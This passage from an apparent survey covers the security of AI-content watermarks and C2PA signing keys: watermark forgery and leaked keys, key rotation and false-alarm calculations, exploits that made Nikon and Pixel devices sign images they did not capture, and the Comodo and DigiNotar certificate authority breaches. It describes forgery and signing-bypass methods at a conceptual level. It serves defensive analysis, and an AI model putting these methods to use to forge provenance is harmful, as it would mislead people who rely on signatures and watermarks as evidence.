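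Ko and Kim agree that an ordinary signature on the image's hash is simpler and better for an unaltered file from a trusted signer. The receipt is useful when the checker doesn't fully trust the signer. In one test, an authorised signer vouched for 100 images without watermarking them. All the ordinary signatures were valid, but PP-Mark rejected every image.

Even then, the receipt does not show that the model made the picture, because the proof never reruns the generator. The 32 positions are also only a sample of the 1,000 recorded values. If 125 of those values are wrong, the sample misses all of them about 1.3% of the time, but if ten are wrong, it misses them about 72% of the time. The checker also needs a reliable way to confirm that b belongs to the company, since anyone can invent a key and calculate a b from it.

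Issuing time and file size are also obstacles. Ko and Kim estimate that a receipt takes 17 seconds to issue, and each one is 2.81 megabytes, larger than many of the images it would accompany. If the receipt gets separated from the image, only the score is left.

PP-Mark also leaves producers with a secret to guard. Someone who steals k can issue valid receipts in the producer's name, so Ko and Kim advise producers to change their keys regularly.

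A provider could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had honestly reported its private detector's result. That would help with the court case that Fairoze and colleagues describe, but attackers could still learn from the results.

### Why no mark does everything

People want a watermark that anyone can check, that survives editing, and that nobody can forge. Surviving editing already conflicts with preventing forgery, and a public detector makes the conflict worse. An attacker can use the detector to search for edits that change a marked text just enough to be rejected, or that get a forged one accepted.

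*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, an early attempt from 2023, aimed for a detector that everyone could inspect without learning how to make the mark. Because repeated trials against the detector would make the mark easy to remove, the paper assumed that attackers attempting removal had no access to it, which is a strange assumption for a public detector.

The newer scheme in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses a different kind of signature, one that stays valid as long as the text remains close enough to the original. This should fix much of the fragility in the design by Fairoze and colleagues. But small edits could still produce a forgery. If the measure of closeness tolerates deleting one "not", the signature will still be valid on the altered text.

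*Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, shows that an image watermark can in theory be both publicly detectable and robust. But it finds that current machine learning can't produce the robust embedding models such a scheme needs.

The choice therefore depends on how people will use the result. A platform that wants to label AI-generated images can use a robust watermark behind a yes-or-no service and accept that a few labels will be wrong. That isn't good enough when a match could discredit a witness's video or end someone's career. In those cases, a match on an edited copy should prompt a search for the original file and its signature, but shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

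## Replacing a leaked watermark key

A provider can switch to a new watermark key on the day it learns of a leak, but anyone who has the leaked key can keep adding the old watermark to new material.

Timestamps can separate honest signatures from later forgeries, but most watermarks carry no trusted date, so a detector can't distinguish text that a chatbot marked in March from text that a thief marked later with the same key. An image watermark can hold a short message, and the version of Google's image watermark evaluated in *SynthID-Image* (2025) has room for 136 bits, which is enough for a date. But someone who has the key can presumably write any date.

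After a key leaks, the provider has two bad options. If its detector keeps accepting the old key, it will also accept forgeries. If the provider withdraws the key, AI content watermarked with it will test as unmarked, including the fakes that the watermark was meant to expose.

### Changing keys on a schedule

A provider can limit the damage from a leak by switching to a new watermark key regularly, say every month. If the March key leaks, only watermarks made in March are in doubt.

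The schedule also protects footage of later events. Suppose someone steals the March key in June and uses it to mark a real video of a protest that took place in May. The provider can point out that it stopped using that key before the protest, so its model can't have made the video. This works only if every copy of the model changed keys on time, including copies in other companies' clouds. The schedule doesn't help with a video of a February event, or with a text that mentions no datable event.

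Old watermark keys are harder to get rid of than old signing keys. A company can destroy a retired signing key because the public key is enough to check old signatures, but a shared-secret watermark detector needs each old key for as long as the provider wants to recognise content marked with it. Google expects to run several versions of its image watermark at once for this reason, and *SynthID-Image* warns that versions may inherit each other's weaknesses. A thief who breaks into the detector may get every key the provider has ever used. The machines that generate content need only the current key, so a break-in there should expose only one month's key, provided that the company created each key separately rather than deriving them all from one master secret.

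Changing the key regularly does little to stop a forger who learns the watermark from a model's output. Aremu and colleagues explain that a provider with a single key would have to replace it after releasing some number of watermarked samples, and that the best number is unclear. The forger in their experiments did well with 10,000 texts, which a paying customer could probably collect within a month. A forged March watermark also works in June if the detector still accepts watermarks from March.

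### Testing for many keys at once

Each extra key a detector checks raises the chance that unwatermarked text will match one by accident. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, studied this effect in watermarking schemes that assign each user a separate key. Checking text against a collection of old monthly keys has the same effect.

Suppose a provider keeps 24 monthly keys and wants at most 1 unmarked text in 10,000 to match any of them. If it ran each test at 1 in 10,000, the total could reach 24 in 10,000, or about 1 in 417. It has to divide the limit by the number of keys:

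(1/10,000) / 24 = 1/240,000

This division is safe even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one false match can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Aremu and colleagues use a formula that assumes independence and gives almost the same figure here. There is some evidence that wrong keys match at the rate the calculation assumes. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a test of marked text against ten wrong keys, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, in which each wrong key matched about 1% of the time.

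If the scores of unmarked texts follow a bell curve, a 1-in-10,000 test needs a score 3.72 standard errors above the average, and a 1-in-240,000 test needs 4.46. A marked text's lead over the average, counted in standard errors, grows with the square root of its length. The length needed therefore rises by a factor of

(4.46 / 3.72)² ≈ 1.44

or about 44%. The table applies this to the earlier SynthID-Text example, in which a marked text has 30 values per word and an average score of 0.52. The last row is for a company with ten models that each have their own 24 keys.

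| Keys tested | Limit for each test | Threshold in standard errors | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 288 |
| 24 | 1 in 240,000 | 4.46 | 414 |
| 240 | 1 in 2.4 million | 4.93 | 506 |

A marked text of the length shown reaches the threshold only about half the time. To catch 90% of marked texts, the provider needs longer texts in every row, though the required length then increases by about 32% from one key to 24. At either detection rate, the required length grows slowly with the number of keys. Going from 24 keys to 240 adds only about another 22%, so false alarms alone are not a strong reason to avoid changing keys frequently.

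The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that scores follow a bell curve. *SynthID-Image* warns that very low error rates derived from an assumed distribution can be misleading, and Google instead measures error rates on large sets of unmarked images. Its method ranks a score against n unmarked examples, so the smallest false-alarm probability it can report is 1/(n + 1). A test with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 240,000 therefore needs at least 239,999 unmarked examples.

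A new key may also require a new detector. *Introducing SynthID Text* (Hugging Face, 2024), which announced the public release of Google's text watermark, tells developers to train a detector for every watermark configuration and recommends using at least 10,000 examples. Changing keys monthly would therefore require twelve rounds of training a year. Models that split text into tokens the same way can share a configuration and a detector, which saves work, but one leak then affects all of them.

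Fu and Russell reduce false alarms by putting two marks in each text. A hash of the preceding tokens determines whether the next token carries a general mark, which is the same for all users, or a mark that identifies the user. The detector checks for the general mark first, so the false-alarm rate no longer rises with the number of users. A provider could use the second mark to identify the month instead. But the general mark would then need a key that never changes, and a leak of that key would affect every month.

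### Records that outlast the key

Keeping the old keys is not enough to read old marks. SynthID-Text calculates its scores from the four preceding tokens, so a detector that splits words differently from the original model gets different scores. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, a July review of what large-scale use of text watermarks requires, therefore want providers to keep a permanent record of each version they deploy. It should contain:

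- an identifier for the configuration
- the detector and key versions
- the period during which they were valid
- the models and tokenizers they support (a tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens)
- how the provider calibrated the detector
- its policy for managing the keys

With these records, an auditor can test a two-year-old text under the settings that produced it. Phan and colleagues also want providers to report the false-alarm rate for all the keys in use together, since the rate for a single key is lower than the one users will experience. They note that existing benchmarks are mostly static, so there is little evidence of how well watermarks remain readable through years of new models and keys.

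The validity period matters most after a leak. To use the argument about the May protest, a provider has to prove when each of its services stopped using the March key. A record that the provider could have rewritten afterwards would convince few people, so an independent party should timestamp each entry.

### Withdrawing an epoch

Ko and Kim recommend that each producer using PP-Mark, their image watermark with cryptographic receipts, keep a small set of active keys, one per epoch. The image's metadata identifies the key used. If a key leaks, the producer puts it on a public revocation list, and checkers reject every receipt from that epoch. Receipts from other epochs remain valid. They also suggest storing the epoch, the rotation policy and the address of the revocation list in the image's Content Credentials.

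The advice to withdraw an epoch is sensible, but it invalidates that epoch's genuine receipts along with the forged ones. Ko and Kim's rules don't include a trusted timestamp, which could save receipts that can be shown to predate the leak. The advice also depends on metadata to identify the key. A pasted paragraph has nowhere to put a key identifier, so its detector has to try all the keys.

For ordinary watermarks, the detector should probably report that the content matches a key that may have leaked and that the match needs other evidence, rather than simply accept or reject the old key. The provider often won't know when the key was stolen, in which case it should treat the whole epoch as suspect.

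### What a match is worth after a leak

The likelihood ratio measures how much a match should change someone's mind. It compares how often the detector finds the mark on the provider's own content with how often it finds it on everything else. If the rates are 90% and 0.01%, the ratio is

0.90 / 0.0001 = 9,000

Now suppose the key leaks and forgers mark 1% of the other content. The detector finds the mark on that 1%, and by accident on 0.01% of the rest, so the ratio falls to

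0.90 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 89

An editor who thought there was a 10% chance that a picture came from the provider's model starts with odds of 1 to 9. A watermark match raises the odds to 1,000 to 1 before the leak, but only to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%, after it.

Screening large numbers of documents is less reliable, because most of them are unmarked. Phan and colleagues consider a million documents, of which one in 1,000 carries a mark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, produces about 900 correct matches and 999 wrong ones. That example involves no forgery. If 1% of the other documents carried forged marks, there would be about 10,000 wrong matches alongside the 900 correct ones, even with the lower false-alarm rate above.

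In a dispute, even a ratio of 89 is probably too high, since forgers don't choose their targets at random. If they had marked half of the genuine videos that someone wanted to discredit, the ratio for those videos would be about 1.8, and the editor's 10% would rise only to 17%.

### Other evidence for an old mark

A provider can check a suspect mark against a log of what its models generated. Google explored this for images, using software that reduces each generated image to a fingerprint, a short numerical description that stays similar when someone edits the picture, and stores the fingerprint in a database. The checker can guard against forgery by requiring both the right watermark and a matching fingerprint.

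Suppose a log search finds 95% of the provider's content and wrongly matches 0.1% of everything else, including forgeries. A match would multiply the ratio of 89 by 950, to about 85,000, and a failed search would lower it from 89 to about 4.5. A good log could therefore restore most of the evidential value that the leak destroyed.

*SynthID-Image* points out, however, that storing logs costs money and that false matches increase as the database grows, so a provider may have to delete fingerprints after a set time. It would then lose this backup first for old content, which is also the content it has to keep old keys for. The provider also has to start logging before a leak, because it can't reconstruct the log afterwards.

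How much a log intrudes on users' privacy depends on what it contains. Full conversations are the best evidence because they reveal even small changes to a genuine answer, but they are also the most intrusive. Fingerprints reveal less, and neither kind of log needs the user's name to show that a model wrote something. Watermarks that identify users can also expose them. Fu and Russell give the example of someone who has an AI rephrase a text to hide their identity, but the watermark links the text to their account. Phan and colleagues say a provider that links watermarks to people must decide who may look up those links and how long to keep them.

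According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional. Another firm, Kennedys, reported that a draft told providers to consider privacy, security and the difficulty of running such systems at scale. Making logs optional is defensible on privacy grounds, but a provider can then comply with the Code and still have nothing to check a mark made with a leaked key against.

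Dated evidence from outside the provider avoids some of these problems. A photographer can have a hash of the original video timestamped on the day of filming. If a copy with an AI watermark appears later, the photographer can show that the unmarked version existed first. Timestamps also help confirm AI content, because if a marked file provably existed before the key was stolen, the thief can't have made it. The signed detection results that the Code offers could serve the same purpose. But a hash identifies only the exact file, and few people have a file timestamped before they expect a dispute.

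The Code's signed metadata should also provide a date, since IPTC notes that the Code requires a timestamp wherever the system has access to the time. That date is lost if a platform strips the metadata. Signed metadata also carries privacy risks. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, complained that the Code's second draft acknowledged privacy concerns about watermarks and logs but not about signed metadata.

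A second watermark with a separate key is useful only if the thief didn't get both keys. The provider could keep the second detector on different machines and never open it to the public, but the generator still needs both keys, so a break-in there would expose both. If two text watermarks each use half the tokens, each needs about twice as much text to give the same strength of evidence. A missing second watermark isn't proof of forgery, because editing may have removed it.

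### What providers have published

Google's public guidance covers parts of the problem. Hugging Face's announcement tells developers to store their watermark configuration securely and privately, because others could otherwise copy the mark. *SynthID-Image* explains why old watermark versions must remain detectable. Neither the announcement nor the paper's discussion of versions gives a schedule for changing keys or a procedure for handling a leak, and it's unclear whether any other provider has published either.

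A provider may reasonably keep the exact timing of key changes secret, but secrecy about how it would respond to a leak is harder to justify. A student or journalist whose work a detector has already flagged needs to know whether the provider would tell them about a leak and whether it would retest their work.

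## How devices and services keep content-signing keys

A signing key can be kept in fewer places than a watermark key, because only the machine that signs needs it. For an AI image generator, that machine is normally a server in the company's data center. A camera or phone does its own signing, so its key is on a device owned by a customer, who may try to forge content.

### One key for everything, or one for each device

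A company can keep its signing key in a cloud service, give each device its own key, or put the same key in every device of a product line.

With cloud signing, the company's software sends a record to a service and gets a signature back. The key can stay inside an HSM, and the company's own staff run the machines around it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, rates this the safest arrangement, mainly because a company can trust its administrators to run the service properly. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells cloud services, and the reasoning fails if an administrator is bribed. But signing on a personal computer is often less safe, because the owner is usually also the administrator, and most operating systems let an administrator replace or alter any program, including the one that writes Content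 Credentials.

Cloud signing is risky because one key may sign millions of pictures, and an intruder who copies it can sign forgeries in the company's name from anywhere. Cloud signing also needs an internet connection. Young and colleagues accept that online services are neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. Someone filming police violence, for example, may have no signal, or may not want to send the footage to a company first.

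A key on the device works offline. If each device has its own, a thief who copies one key can forge only in that device's name, whereas a shared key lets the owner of one camera forge pictures from all of them. Suppose a maker sells a million cameras, and the chance that somebody extracts the key from any given camera within a year is one in a million. If the cameras share a key and the attempts are independent, the chance that somebody extracts it that year is

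1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With separate keys, the maker should still expect about one extraction a year, but each one exposes a single camera.

Giving each device its own key helps much less when one flaw affects every device. A forger needs only one working camera, and if the maker withdraws that camera's certificate, the forger can buy another and repeat the attack.

| Where the key is | If someone copies one key | If someone misuses one machine or account | What the company puts in doubt by withdrawing the key |
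|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud signing service | Forgeries in the company's name | Forgeries until the company notices and cuts off access | Everything the service signed with that key |
| One key per device | Forgeries in one device's name | Forgeries from one device, or from many if they share a flaw | One device's pictures |
| One key per product line | Forgeries in the name of every device | Forgeries that the key can't trace to a device | Every device's pictures |

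Trusted timestamps can rescue some of the honest pictures in the last column, if the company knows when the trouble started.

### The camera keys of 2010 and 2011

Long before C2PA existed, Canon and Nikon sold professional cameras that could attach authentication data to a picture, along with tools for checking it. The Russian software company ElcomSoft defeated both systems.

In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov, a researcher at ElcomSoft, showed how to extract the secret keys from Canon's cameras. Canon used a keyed hash, so the same key both made and checked the authentication data, as with most watermarks. In at least one version of the scheme, every camera of a given model shared that key. ElcomSoft published fake pictures that passed Canon's check, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the Moon.

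Nikon used a key pair, which is a better design, but in April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the private key from a Nikon camera. It published altered pictures that Nikon's software accepted as genuine.

Sklyarov advised Canon to move the calculation into a chip that never reveals the secret, and to stop cameras from running other people's code, which could use the chip without permission. Manufacturers have since made good progress on the first recommendation, but the second has been much harder to follow.

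### From the interim list to the conformance program

C2PA's early rules dealt more with who signed than with how the signer kept the key. Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any certificate authority and ask C2PA to add it to the interim trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* explains that the simplest and cheapest kind was usually one meant for signing email, and that buying it from some certificate authorities might take little more than clicking a "Buy" button. The guide does not cover key handling beyond telling developers to protect their keys well and not to send them by email.

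The official C2PA trust list has replaced the interim one. The accompanying Certificate Policy sets requirements for the certificate authorities that issue certificates for Content Credentials and for the products that use them. C2PA says any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the policy can join the list. Since the start of 2026, a product has had to get its certificate from an authority on that list to conform.

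C2PA lets the older certificates on the frozen interim list remain in use until they expire, and it will always treat content signed while they were valid as valid under the old rules. This keeps honest people's pictures from failing validation, but signers who never went through the new checks can keep signing for some time. A validator that uses both lists must show viewers which one a signer is on.

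Those checks make up the conformance program. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant must sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents that explain how its product generates and stores its keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack. The program's staff follow up on anything unclear and add successful products to a public list.

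The developer then takes its approval to a certificate authority. One of them, SSL.com, asks for C2PA's letter confirming conformance and a signing request containing the product's public key. It also verifies the organisation's legal identity, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The private key can stay where the developer generated it.

How closely anyone examines the product is disputed. C2PA began with self-assertion, in which applicants declared that they met the requirements. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), it did so because audits would have been complex and it wanted to start quickly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that certification still relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's behavior or source code. They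 also found that the program defined no security requirements for validators.

Young and colleagues are more positive, describing the program as a transparent, industry-wide process. Neither account is ideal, because Microsoft helped found C2PA and Golaszewski and colleagues studied an early version of the program, but the two agree on most of the facts. A document review can catch a bad plan for storing keys but is unlikely to catch a menu option that makes a camera sign the wrong picture.

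### What Assurance Levels 1 and 2 require

C2PA gives each approved product a maximum assurance level, which indicates how confident people can be that what the product signs reflects its intended behavior. There are two levels so far. A particular copy may get a lower level than the product's maximum, for example if it runs on a less secure device.

Applicants for either level must document their key storage, but Level 1, the lower one, doesn't require the hardware-backed evidence that Level 2 does. A phone app on a device without the necessary security hardware can't get above Level 1.

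Level 2 relies on attestation, in which a device's security hardware signs a statement about the state of the device and its software. The certificate authority checks this statement before it issues a certificate. The Pixel Camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones has reached Level 2, and Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain what Google's certificate authority verifies:

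- the request comes from a genuine physical phone
- the phone started up securely in a certified version of Android, with patches of a known age
- a trusted, registered app made the request
- the phone created the private key inside its security chip, the Titan M2

The chip stores the key and signs with it on request, much like a small HSM. It is independently certified as strongly resistant to key extraction and tampering. Lynch and Hanna reported in September 2025 that mobile apps could reach Level 2 only on Android, so an iPhone app could then have reached Level 1 at best.

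Attestation is a much stronger safeguard than a developer's one-time description of its design to C2PA, because it lets the certificate authority check every phone that asks for a certificate. But the check covers only the phone's condition at the time of the request, so it can miss a forger who acts later or in a way that the attestation doesn't measure.

Each Google Pixel phone has its own keys, and each key signs only one picture. If a phone reused a key, someone could link a photo that its owner posted under their real name to one they posted anonymously. A thief who copied one key would also gain little, because a second picture signed with the same key would be evidence of forgery.

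The phone can timestamp its own pictures offline, using a clock that Google keeps separate from the ordinary Android one. But the timestamp then comes from the same device as the signature instead of from an independent service, so a viewer has to trust the phone for both.

An assurance level is of little use to viewers who never see it. Young and colleagues point out that C2PA had not yet produced guidance on how to display the levels. One platform might show the level, while another might hide records with a low one. Viewers would probably find these differences confusing.

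### Rules for news publishers

A newspaper's key raises a different problem from a camera's, because the newspaper uses it to show readers that it vouches for a picture, whoever took it. The IPTC keeps its own list of verified publishers' certificates and last updated the rules for this list on 2 November 2026.

IPTC sets most of its key-handling requirements through the certificate authorities. Each authority must have a policy for the secure handling of private keys, require publishers to report any breach of it, and revoke the certificate when a breach is reported. The authority must also run an online service where validators can check whether a certificate is still valid. Before issuing a certificate, it must confirm that the publisher is a real registered organisation and that the person requesting the certificate acts on the publisher's behalf.

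Suppose a policy requires a publisher to keep its key in an HSM, and during an outage an engineer copies it to a laptop to get pictures out on time. Under these rules, the publisher has to report the copy and will lose its certificate, even if nobody stole the key. That is the right response, since nobody can prove that a laptop never leaked a file. But the rules depend on the engineer and the publisher to report the copy, and losing the certificate gives them a reason not to.

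The IPTC also bans shared keys, so a publisher's certificate may sign content only for that publisher. Some vendors sell publishing software that signs for several customers with one certificate. The IPTC won't list such a certificate because listing it would make every customer a verified news publisher. A small website could then sign with the same standing as a national broadcaster that used the same software. The ban is less convenient for smaller publishers, since each needs its own certificate, but it also keeps a leak at one publisher from spreading to the others.

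### A Nikon camera signs a picture it did not take

In September 2025, soon after Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't captured. ElcomSoft had extracted Nikon's key fourteen years earlier, but Horshack didn't need the key.

The trouble came from multiple exposure, a feature that blends several shots into one picture. The camera let the photographer use an existing file from the memory card as one of the shots, without checking whether the same camera had taken it. It then signed the blended result as a picture it had taken. Horshack used a file from a second Z6III that had no Content Credentials, and blended it with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The only visible content was a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality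 Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the public Verify tool accepted the picture as authentic.

Horshack's account in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* shows that he had not broken the cryptography. The key remained secret, the signature was mathematically correct, and the camera ran Nikon's own software. He also warned that someone could put an AI-generated picture into the input file. Golaszewski and colleagues report that he later showed how to make the camera sign an AI image.

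Engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its special authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A better chip would not have prevented it, because the request to sign came from the camera's legitimate software. Nikon could have made the camera reject unsigned files as inputs, as PetaPixel suggested, or leave multiple exposures unsigned, as Horshack suggested. Neither change would inconvenience photographers much.

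Nikon told PetaPixel that an investigation was under way, then suspended its authenticity service and later revoked the certificates involved. The feature was officially in beta, which is some excuse, but anyone with the camera could use it, and viewers who saw a valid signature could not tell that it came from a beta feature.

The flaw was also easy to exploit. Horshack needed two cameras, a memory card and the manual, whereas ElcomSoft had needed specialists who could reverse-engineer a camera's software in 2010 and 2011. Companies that test signing products therefore have to examine the key, the chip and every feature that can feed a picture to the signer. A modern camera or editing program has many such features.

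### A Pixel phone signs arbitrary images

In August 2026, security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that someone who takes full control of a Pixel phone can make it sign any image as a photograph from the Pixel Camera app. This problem is harder to fix than the Nikon flaw, which was a mistake in one feature that a firmware update could fix.

The key never leaves the security chip. The chip accepts requests from Android, and Android is supposed to let only the camera app use the camera app's key. An attacker who controls Android can impersonate the app and submit any file for signing. The chip cannot check whether the file came from the image sensor, because it receives only the data that Android passes to it.

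Attestation is meant to keep compromised phones from getting certificates. It catches the usual way of taking control of an Android phone, which requires the owner to unlock the startup software. The attestation shows that it is unlocked, and Google refuses to issue a certificate. But an attacker who exploits a flaw while the phone is running doesn't have to unlock the startup software or replace the official version of Android. The attestation still looks normal, so Google's servers keep issuing certificates to the phone.

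Buchanan demonstrated this with an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks identified as an unedited photograph. A YouTube video that no camera had captured also carried the label "captured with a camera". Anyone could check the image with the Verify tool, which makes it unusually strong evidence. Buchanan chose Pixel phones because Google had advertised their camera app as meeting the highest level in C2PA's program.

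Young and colleagues had correctly warned seven months earlier that hardware is much better at stopping extraction of a key than at stopping an unauthorised program from using it, and Buchanan's work is a clear example. But the finding weakens their argument that this problem is fairly manageable on phones because Android and iOS can tell whether the owner has taken control of the device and can protect apps from the owner. Buchanan's attack succeeds because Android sometimes fails to detect that the owner has taken control.

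Google's original announcement, by Lynch and Hanna, acknowledged that the security of any signed claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current patches. A certificate authority can use attestation to identify phones that lack recent updates and refuse them certificates, which should exclude attackers who rely on old flaws.

Buchanan gives several reasons why that isn't enough. When the article appeared, public software could take control of even fully patched Pixels, and AI models were helping people find such flaws faster than Google could release fixes. Governments and phone forensics companies collect flaws without disclosing them, and they are among the organisations people would least want forging evidence. Phones are also open to cheap physical attacks on their hardware, which Buchanan used first, and a software update usually can't fix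 hardware that people have already bought.

The claim that nobody can realistically fix the problem may be a little too strong, because manufacturers can make these attacks harder. Buchanan's original physical attack stopped working on a Samsung phone after an update turned on an extra layer of protection, although it still worked on Pixels. But a forger needs only one flaw and one phone, and manufacturers seem unlikely to eliminate every flaw in an operating system as large as Android.

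Google's one-key-per-picture design makes it harder to recover from a compromised Pixel. If each phone had one long-lived key, Google could invalidate all of a phone's forgeries by withdrawing its certificate. Instead, a compromised Pixel can keep obtaining new keys, and the keys don't show which pictures came from the same phone. Google also doesn't log information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a user. That policy protects photographers, but it probably also makes it difficult to find a phone's other forgeries after someone exposes one.

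Buchanan reported the problems to the parties concerned at least 90 days before publishing the article. On the day it appeared, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from the YouTube video, presumably because someone at Google removed it by hand, and Buchanan linked to another video instead. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a formal reply.

Level 2 is supposed to give people confidence that the app behaved as intended, but here the app didn't take the picture at all. The cryptography arguably worked as designed, since C2PA bases trust on the identity of the product associated with the signing key, but people need more than proof of identity from a camera.

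### Who holds the key, and whether the statement is true

A valid signature doesn't show that the statements in a record are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also points out. Someone who relies on a signed photograph as evidence of a real event therefore has to accept several further things:

- only the camera or app named in the certificate could use the key
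- that camera or app signed what its sensor recorded
- the sensor was facing the event, and not a screen or a print

Cryptography doesn't establish any of them. ElcomSoft defeated the first by copying keys, and Buchanan did so by using a key where it was stored. Horshack's camera failed on the second.

Engineers can make it harder to get a fake picture signed by signing pictures closer to the image sensor. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a protected hardware path from the sensor to a secure part of the processor, which signs the picture before the main operating system can interfere. The time and location would also come from trusted hardware. If the secure part signed only what arrived along that path, an attacker who had taken over Android could no longer get it to sign a file of their own.

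Apple has started to sell a similar system. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has a mode called Reference Image that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud then develops the data into a finished picture and adds an Apple signature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The system combines a key on the device with one in the cloud, and it relies on Apple rather than C2PA for trust. It should be much harder to attack through the phone's software than the Pixel design. But the cloud signature and Apple's promise of anonymity both bring back the risk of depending on one company's service, as developers pointed out.

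The same developers also raised the possibility of photographing a fake image on a screen. Buchanan had predicted before the launch that this might be the easiest remaining attack, because Apple controls both the hardware and the software. A sensor-level signature would be accurate, since the sensor did record those pixels, but a viewer could still mistake a photograph of a fake for a photograph of an event.

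The signature is still useful. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the feature, though some questions remain open. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy capture fifteen years earlier, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. For people whose footage is dismissed this way, a signature that rules out later editing answers the most common accusation. Staging a convincing scene in front of a lens is also more work for a forger than signing a file.

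The signature may not cover all the information that viewers see. C2PA allows a product to leave parts of a file unprotected so that people can, for example, remove their location later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced it with a false one without using any key, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. This could mislead an editor checking where a picture came from, which is worse than having no location.

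AI companies have an easier job than camera makers. When a company generates and signs an image in its own data center, it knows that its model made the image. That claim doesn't depend on a sensor or a device in a stranger's hands, and a forger would have to compromise the service itself. The company loses this advantage if it moves generation and signing to its customers' computers. Young and colleagues expect signing there to produce misleading records, including real photographs marked as AI-made, and worry that these records would also damage trust in those signed in the cloud.

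## What certificate authority failures show

A certificate authority's key is more useful to a forger than any key it certifies, because its holder can certify a new key in the name of any newspaper, AI company or camera maker. C2PA's authorities are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence of how certificate authorities fail comes from those that certify websites.

Website certificates work nearly the same way as the ones behind Content Credentials. Before a browser shows a bank's page, it checks a certificate that ties the bank's web address to a public key, and it accepts certificates only from authorities it trusts. An attacker who has a false certificate and can intercept a customer's connection can pose as the bank and read the customer's password.

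Certificate authorities usually keep their most important key, the root key, offline. They use it to certify a few intermediate keys, which sign the customers' certificates. Browsers keep a list of the root keys they trust, so an authority can revoke a bad intermediate key without losing its place on the list.

### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011 an intruder obtained the username and password of a reseller that could approve certificates on behalf of Comodo, one of the largest authorities. The intruder ordered nine certificates for seven domain names, including those of the Yahoo and Skype login pages. Comodo's own keys stayed safe, but its systems used them to sign what the intruder requested through the reseller's account.

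Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the certificates and reported the problem to browser makers, as Mozilla's *Firefox Blocking Fraudulent Certificates* (2011) acknowledges. The public found out about a week later, and Mozilla conceded that it should have informed web users sooner. Mozilla asked Comodo to publish a full account, drop the reseller and stop signing customers' certificates directly with its root key. If a browser blocks a root used that way, it also breaks every honest customer's site. Comodo suspended the reseller, and its early checks found no sign that anyone had used the certificates.

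The Dutch authority DigiNotar handled its break-in much worse. The security company Fox-IT investigated and published its findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software. By 10 July, the intruder had reached the servers that issued certificates and produced the first false one. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found but missed one for google.com, and it told neither the browser makers nor the public.

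In August someone used that certificate to intercept Gmail connections in Iran. Browsers normally checked with DigiNotar's server that the certificate was still valid, and Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses in those checks, nearly all Iranian. The interception came to light only because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. An Iranian user saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 41 days after it discovered the break-in.

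DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, which staff unlocked with smartcards. At least some of the keys appear to have stayed unlocked so that the servers could publish revocation lists automatically, and the intruder could use them without copying them. Fox-IT found 531 false certificates. The intruder had tampered with the records, which DigiNotar stored on the same servers, so nobody could be sure the count was complete. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, the Dutch government took over its operations, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

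Comodo survived partly because it disclosed the breach and knew exactly which nine certificates were fraudulent. Its size probably helped too, since removing it from browsers' trust lists would have broken a large share of the web's secure sites.

Mozilla responded to the DigiNotar breach by demanding that every authority audit its security, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach*. Comodo had already proposed a different remedy that April, in which a website's owner would publish the name of the authority allowed to certify the site. A version of this later became standard, and authorities now have to check for such a record before they issue a certificate. The check stops an honest authority from issuing a certificate by mistake, but an intruder who controls the authority can skip it.

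### How Certificate Transparency works

Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to fix a weakness that DigiNotar had exposed. An authority could issue a certificate for google.com without Google ever finding out. Certificate Transparency is a set of transparency logs for website certificates, and it works as follows:

1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate, which browsers would refuse, and sends it to several independent logs.
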